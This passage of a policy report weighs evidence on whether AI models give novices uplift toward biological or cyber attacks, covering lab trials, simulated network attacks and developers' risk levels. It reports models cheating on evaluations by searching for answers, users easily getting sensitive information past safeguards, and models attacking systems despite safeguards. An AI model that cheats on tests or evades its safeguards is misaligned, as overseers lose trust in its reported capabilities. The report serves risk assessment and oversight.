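Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. They also register the main outcome in advance. Even if a model has no effect, a trial that measures 20 outcomes will produce, on average, one "significant" result at the usual 5% level, and a researcher who chose the main outcome afterward could choose that one.

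The early trials measured written plans, and a person who can write a plan may still be unable to carry it out. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. A research version of GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

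### A trial in a working laboratory

Trials of hands-on work are rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic exercise with bacteria. The pilot was large enough to test whether such a trial is practical, but far too small to estimate the effect of AI.

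The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

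The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a benign virus and measure genetic material. Active Site, the nonprofit that organized the trial, gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and its list of supplies included many irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

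The registered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results in advance. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

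Other results looked better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, and did so about six days sooner than the internet group, where 55.3% succeeded. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least this favorable to AI 5.9% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. That analysis is less trustworthy because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, and because it was one of several comparisons.

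Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has normally completed the earlier ones. A statistical model of how far people got gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped. AI apparently helped more novices start the tasks and get further in them, but didn't help more of them finish.

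The participants' opinions are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped.

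### What "no significant difference" means

The main result is too imprecise to show whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI having cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or having multiplied it by about two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

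A trial's power is the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real. Suppose AI truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. In groups of this size, about five people would succeed without AI and ten with it, an average difference of 6.6 percentage points. The difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.645 × 4.8, or about 7.9 points, which is more than a true doubling produces on average. The observed difference would exceed 7.9 points only about 39% of the time, so the trial would probably miss a real doubling.

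Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation and got 36% for a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise to about 12.4%, and 73% for a tripling. The trial was weaker than they had planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than their advisers or pilot tests had suggested. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* draws the suitably modest conclusion that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Vaccaro and colleagues would make such claims more exact with an equivalence test, in which researchers state beforehand the largest effect they would tolerate and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. The laboratory data exclude a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

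After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the many successes at growing cells help to estimate its effect on tasks where few people succeeded. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This figure is for a single task, although people often quote it, rounded to 1.4, as the result for the whole trial. The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

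The best guess is thus a modest benefit, but it depends on an analysis not planned before the trial. The trial did not prove that chatbots are harmless to biosecurity or establish a 1.4-fold effect.

### Wrong plans or unskilled hands

One common explanation of the result is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't get from text. If the novices failed because they lacked this skill, better chatbots might not change much, but they could if the cause was bad advice from the models.

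Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this for the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right starting materials and a suitable method, which a model with enough information ought to be able to do. In the original trial, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had ordered several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

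| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Right materials somewhere in the request | 56 |
| Right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Right materials and a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people had a workable plan and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. In the corrected count, only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one.

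As a rough estimate, better advice might have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25, if all 60 people had arrived with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. This is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan were likely also more careful at the bench. Still, wrong plans could account for a large part of the failures, and most people would have failed even with a perfect plan.

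It is harder to tell how many of the wrong plans were caused by the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues also saw the models produce wrong sequences and recommend wrong materials. But the 2025 models did much worse when the question was poorly written, and novices write poor questions. It is also unclear whether AI made anyone's plan worse. Hong and colleagues report that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relies on the requests, which proved very misleading in the AI group.

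Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with bad questions, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio has some stake in the matter because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions whose practical relevance the 2025 trial had put in doubt. The prediction is still reasonable, but correct answers to old questions don't show that a model can help a novice finish a task. A new trial might also fail to detect a gain. If perfect plans doubled the completion rate for all the core tasks, as they might have for the DNA task, the rate would rise from 5.2% to about 11%, and a trial of the same size would probably find no significant difference again.

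### A fourfold gain on a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published a trial that seemed to show the opposite. They gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

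The published ratio of 4.16 sounds larger than the gain in ability it describes. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the accuracies as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong. Those accuracies give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model rather than a simple comparison of averages.

Only ten of the 57 participants did the written and multiple-choice work, which made up six of the eight sets. They came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, so assignment was not random. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, which is useful in so small a group, but ten people can't represent novices in general. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and typically completed one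 task each. Some participants in both groups had tested language models before, which an ordinary novice would not have done.

The difference between laboratory and computer tasks explains more of the disagreement between the trials than the models or luck do. Participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so different models do not explain it. Luck is not a convincing explanation because the interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62 and the one for computer tasks starts at 2.63.

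On a computer task, a model can produce the answer, and the novice only has to recognize it and copy it down. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and the models often scored higher than the novices using them. Much of the measured uplift may therefore be the model's own ability, reduced by the novices' mistakes in using it.

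The trials also left different amounts of room for improvement. No success rate can exceed 100%, so when 55% of the internet group can already grow cells, AI can multiply the rate by at most 1.8. When a control group answers 5% of questions correctly, AI can multiply the rate by up to 20. The laboratory participants also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so the internet group could learn from its failures. A person who answers a test question gets no such feedback and can't correct a wrong answer.

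These differences make the two results compatible. The models of mid-2025 could tell novices much that they would not have found themselves, but this knowledge did little to help them complete a long physical procedure. The computer trial is evidence about how much help a model can give, an early step on the path from compute to harm. California's law is worded in terms of this step, since it refers to expert-level help with a weapon. The laboratory trial is evidence about a later step, the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the quantity used to calculate expected harm.

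Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. An estimate that assumed public chatbots would refuse most such requests would have been wrong for 2025 models.

### How far a trial is from an attack

The stand-in tasks leave out much of what an attacker would need to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that no published experiment has tested whether AI helps anyone make a dangerous pathogen or produce one in quantity. Such an experiment would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A Microsoft team designed modified DNA sequences to test the screening used by mail-order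 suppliers. It was warned that others might see making the sequences as weapons development, and it made none of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks along many dimensions, so that researchers can calculate how similar two tasks are. A safe task would qualify as a stand-in for a dangerous one if performance on it explained more than a quarter of the variation in performance on other, similar tasks. This would be better than relying on intuition, but researchers can check the method only on tasks that are safe to run, so they would still have to assume that it holds for dangerous ones.

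The participants also differ from attackers, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Active Site's volunteers received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. They had to work alone and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A terrorist could spend years on the project and recruit helpers, but would have to find equipment and avoid the police. The average effect on volunteers may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the danger could come from a few unusually able people. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more than others, such as people with stronger reasoning skills, and found none, but they had enough successes to check this only for growing cells.

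Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might have a better chance of benefiting from AI than novices. Someone who already works competently in a laboratory needs only the knowledge, and can recognize some of the model's errors. But there are far fewer such people, so the same uplift would apply to fewer potential attackers. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

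Some of the evidence is also not public. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that AI companies publish only brief summaries of their safety tests, with little detail about methods. There is good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how people succeeded could help an attacker. Active Site could not publish without authorization from an advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity and national security. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a confidential register where reviewers could examine a trial's plan before it starts.

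### Standards for the next trials

Research on uplift has had few common rules. Even the word *uplift* has no settled meaning, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines under five principles. The right-hand column below shows how the principles apply to the trials of 2025.

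| Principle | What a reader should ask | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure the ability that matters? | Zhang and colleagues scored answers and computer work, not laboratory work |
| Internal validity | Did AI cause the difference? | Four people in the internet group of Hong and colleagues admitted to occasional use of AI |
| External validity | Which people, tasks and models does the result apply to? | Most of the laboratory participants were undergraduates near Boston |
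| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the evidence strong enough for the claim? | Nine people completed the core laboratory tasks |
| Transparency and repeatability | Can others check the work? | Companies describe their own trials only briefly |

Internal validity also depends on keeping the model version fixed, so that everyone in the AI group receives the same treatment. Neither trial did this, because the researchers let participants use models that came out while the trials were running: GPT-5 in the laboratory trial and Claude Opus 4 in the computer trial. This made the trials more realistic but left some doubt about which models the results apply to.

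The guidelines require that, for any new claim about cause and effect, chance alone would produce such a result less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. The better result for growing cells, at 2.5%, would fail. Vaccaro and colleagues think overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm, so they keep the 5% limit and ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift.

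The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on these choices. The figures below use the standard formula for a two-sided test and assume that 6.6% of participants succeed without AI.

| True effect of AI | People per group, 5% limit and 95% power | People per group, 0.5% limit and 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (13.2% succeed) | about 525 | about 800 |
| 3 times (19.8%) | about 165 | about 250 |
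| 5 times (33%) | about 55 | about 80 |

The laboratory trial had 76 people in each group. By the standard of Vaccaro and colleagues, that was enough to detect a fivefold effect, but about a seventh of the number needed to detect a doubling. Which size of effect a government should care about depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm a successful one would do.

In his post for METR, Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a participant. At that rate, a trial with 525 people in each group would cost $13 million, though the true figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. He regards money as a smaller obstacle than staff, since the project took four people more than a year. He also compares the trial's cost with sets of biology questions for testing models, one of which cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million.

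### Newer models

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of models in between. He accepts that this works only if a company can undo a release. If a trial shows that a chatbot is dangerous, its developer can tighten the safeguards. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so the evidence has to come before release, and a trial that takes a year is too slow to provide it.

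Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps by predicting a new model's uplift from its test scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. There are still too few comparable trials to fit this formula with any confidence, and the two biology trials suggest it would need to treat laboratory work and computer work separately.

Most of the evidence on later models comes from the companies that develop and sell them. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic has run trials since 2025, and that novices' gains with its Claude 4 models contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. They add that some earlier trials in this field had only eight to ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on planning difficult virology experiments with models including Mythos, one of its most capable. They scored 0.64 of the maximum with AI, substantially above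 the 0.37 with the internet alone. According to Hindustan Times, AI also made the experts much faster, but every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

Two trials use the same method outside biology. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. It focused on attackers below expert level and ran from September 2025 to January 2026, so it too mostly concerns models from before 2026. A hacking trial can come closer to the real activity than a biology trial, because participants can attack practice systems with real tools without harming anyone.

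METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two 2026 Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the result shows the gain from using a newer model, not the gain over ordinary tools. It illustrates how quickly a result from a 2025 model can go out of date, at least for work done entirely on a computer.

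Active Site scheduled a second laboratory trial for 2026. Joe Torres, who helped write up the first, told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only slow change. Their median forecast for the AI group's completion rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They forecast this before the reanalysis showed how many participants had started with an unworkable plan. If they are right about 2030, a trial would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 11% from the 6.6% who succeeded without AI.

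## Tests of models on question sets and simulated cyberattacks

Trials with people take months, and developers release new models faster than that, so most of the evidence about the newest models comes from capability tests, in which a model works alone. Researchers give the model tasks, tools and a time limit, then count its successes. The result describes a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm. Whether any harm follows depends on who gets the model and how well their targets are defended.

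A score holds only for the conditions of the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint cyber assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They disabled the safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Customers get the same models with the safeguards on, so the scores overstate what an ordinary account offers. They show what a thief with a stolen copy, or a user who had got past every safeguard, could do.

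### Questions about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems in laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Each question lists statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones.

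Zhang and colleagues used this test in their trial with novices, along with a similar one on human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons.

| Who answered | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Models alone | The best model beat 94% of virologists in an earlier study | 41.1% on average |

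The scores look low because a single misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, a score of 5.1% would mean judging about 55% of statements correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. The experts' score would correspond to 74%, and the score of novices with AI to 77%. By this rough estimate, AI raised novices from near-guessing to about the level of an expert working alone for at most half an hour.

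Novices with a search engine did very badly, so a model with a high score is supplying knowledge that an untrained person can't easily look up. This counts against the view that chatbots only repeat what anyone could find online.

It doesn't establish that a novice could use this knowledge at a laboratory bench. The test describes the problem and lists possible answers, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, without a list of answers to choose from. Hong and colleagues concluded from their laboratory trial that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate the effect on physical work. Another problem is that a model's training data may have included published test questions. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the other test sets online.

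Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model fails most of the questions even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't give much expert help, which gives regulators some reassurance. Regulators lose this reassurance once models outscore most experts, and further gains in the score are of little use for judging how much the danger has grown.

### A simulated attack on a company network

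Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity, because a model can attack a practice system without hurting anyone. The simpler tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. However, each puzzle tests only one of the many skills that a real attack links together.

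AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

The table gives results from 2024 to August 2026. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens except where stated. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

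| Model | Released | Runs completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0 of 10 (10 million tokens) | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 0 of 10 (10 million tokens) | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 0 of 5 each | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early 2026 | 0 of 5 | |
| GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 0 of 10 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
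| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 or 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Tested by May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best closed models in the joint assessment | By August 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Sources differ on how many of ten runs GPT-5.5 completed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder both report AISI's first count of two. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives three and doesn't explain the change.

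The discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 56% (the usual 95% interval), and three in ten with any from 7% to 65%. If GPT-5.5's true rate were 3%, it would still complete two or more runs in about one of every 30 sets of ten. It would complete two or fewer about as rarely if its true rate were 56%. These runs therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 or the first version of Mythos Preview was better at the task. Even five failures in a row, the record of several 2025 models, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

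The trend over time is much clearer than the figure for any one model. The six models in the table that came out between late 2025 and early 2026 completed none of their 40 runs at the full limit, while the two best closed models in the joint assessment completed 13 of 20. Kimi K3 succeeded in one run out of ten and the best model in seven out of ten. That gap probably also reflects a real difference, since chance alone would produce one that large about 2% of the time.

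A jump from no completions to 13 in 20 can still exaggerate how much the models changed, because a model must complete all 32 steps to finish the range. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish 19% of its runs, while one with a 98% chance would finish 52%. In real runs a model can retry a failed step, but the arithmetic shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a new ability. The average number of steps completed rose more smoothly, from 16 to 22 to 28.5.

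These results come largely from a single private AISI range. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) built an open set of simulated networks and tested six frontier systems on them. The systems completed a fair share of the tasks, including some that required them to move deeper into a network after the first break-in, but they were not yet reliable from beginning to end.

### What the simulation leaves out

The Last Ones gives the model access to the network, which real attackers usually have to gain first. No defender watches the network, no security software intervenes, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The designers also built in a route to full control, which not every real network has, so a model that keeps looking will find one.

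AISI concludes from Mythos Preview's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once somebody has given it access and told it to attack. AISI says it can't be sure how the model would fare against a well-defended system.

Later evidence suggests that the absence of defenders matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on network attack simulations, but only from 51% to 52% on tasks that involve evading detection. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

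The simulation is fairly realistic for many organizations, such as small firms that have no security staff and haven't updated their software for months. But attacks on such firms would tend to cause many moderate losses, whereas the California and New York definitions of catastrophe count only the harm from a single incident. An attack large enough to meet those definitions would more likely involve a hospital system, a bank or a power grid, whose defenses the simulation doesn't represent.

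AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI tested the two versions within a few weeks of each other, so a developer can change a result substantially without announcing a new model.

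Flaws in a test can push scores up or down. Models sometimes break the rules, such as by searching the internet for the solution, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. AISI reads the records of its published tests to keep such shortcuts out of the scores. A tight limit on tokens lowers scores because it stops models that might have succeeded with more.

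Tests of models alone can also reveal dangers that don't show up in trials with people. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused puzzles from an earlier RAND trial with people. Participants in that trial had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but AI gave them no statistically significant advantage, and they almost never solved the harder puzzles. Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, solved every puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process froze.

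A chatbot gives instructions that the user still has to carry out. An agent such as Claude Code can both plan a hack and carry it out, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. But the agent can't do the manual work of growing cells, so a rise in scores on hacking tests is a poor guide to what novices can do in biology.

Sperisen and colleagues expect these puzzles, and ranges without defenders, to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. They want tests in which people or programs actively defend the system, although these cost far more to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI helps defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

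### Computing power after training

The finding most directly relevant to compute policy is that success rates rose when models used more computing power while working on a task. A model allowed to produce more tokens can try more approaches, check the results and recover from its mistakes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points. The post illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million.

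That would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, reaching 60% would take another five and a half doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens, and each gain of that size would take twice as many tokens as the one before. On the simulated network, AISI saw no plateau at 100 million tokens and expected the strongest models to do better with more.

The token limit also affects whether a test can detect an ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million, so their zeros in the table were almost inevitable. They may well have failed with 100 million too, since older models tend to stop improving early, but those runs don't show whether they would have.

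AISI's estimates of "time horizons" show how large the effect can be. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. For the best models on AISI's cyber puzzles, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about two hours to about 14. Training compute was the same at both limits, so a law that counts only training compute would treat an attacker the same at either limit.

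The estimated speed of progress also depends on the token limit. Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper. Both estimates rest on few long tasks, because only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more.

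A single long run uses very little compute by the standards of training. Processing a token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. For a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 100 million tokens require

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP,

which is one five-millionth of the American training threshold. One data-center chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do it in about 14 hours. Adding inference to the threshold would therefore hardly change a model's total, unless regulators added up the use of all its customers.

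The price is correspondingly low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made the least progress. The relevant cost for an attacker is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If a model cost $85 a run and succeeded in two runs out of ten, each success would cost $425. A single criminal could afford that, but successfully attacking 100,000 companies would cost $42.5 million and require a great many chips. Access to compute therefore limits the number of attacks much more than it limits any single attack.

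Training compute still matters. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and Opus 4.6 never completed the network attack even with the full 100 million tokens. Extra inference makes a good model more dangerous, but it can't simply replace a better model. A training threshold could still help a regulator find the models worth testing with large token limits. The regulator would then need to know how much compute the tester allowed, because a score may depend more on that amount than on the model.

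Extra inference compute may also help less outside hacking. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A chatbot gets little such feedback in laboratory biology, because an experiment can take days and the model receives only what the user reports. If AISI is right, inference compute matters more for cyberattacks than for pathogens.

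Open-weight models make the use of compute after training harder to control. A company that hosts its own model can limit a customer's tokens or close the account, but it can't restrict someone running a downloaded copy. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. That estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump, though Kimi K3's one completed run came only three months later.

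### From test results to declared levels

Developers use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a level defined in their safety policies. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's definitions of its two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

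A good result on The Last Ones does not by itself meet either description, because the range has almost no defenses. Someone at the company has to judge how a model that succeeds there would perform against a hardened target. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause, which no test measures directly. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. The company had put off deciding where to set one, then dropped the category in February 2026.

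Anthropic does have two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the more severe CB-2, but these also require interpretation. Opus 4.7 met the literal wording of CB-2 but not the company's reading of it, so the same test results could have supported declaring that the model had reached CB-2 or that it had not.

Companies often act before they have proof. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI released Astra in September as its first model at that level. By then it had stronger evidence. Astra had found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own, according to Gooding (*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). Irregular found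 that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which doesn't contradict the Critical rating but shows that assessments of a model's capability depend heavily on how "hardened" is defined.

Acting early can be sensible without being evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a company $1 million, and missing a dangerous model would cost $20 million. Declaring the higher level is then cheaper on average if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. An outsider who sees only the declaration can't tell whether the company thought the chance was 6% or 90%. Knowing the company's interests doesn't help much either, because a declaration brings costs and scrutiny but also advertises a powerful product.

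A declared level is therefore evidence of a hazard, and its strength depends on the tests the company publishes with it. It does not show that anyone has been harmed, and the risk from ordinary users can even fall at the same time if the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test that tries to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 is far less capable than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network when the two government institutes tested it.

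## Recorded incidents and crime figures

Capability tests use practice systems that nobody depends on. Recorded incidents involve real systems and sometimes real victims, so they are more direct evidence of harm. Before an incident can count in favor of compute governance, though, four questions need answers:

1. What harm did anyone measure?
2. What would have happened without the model?
3. Was the model above a compute threshold?
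4. Would any compute rule have prevented the harm?

### What happened

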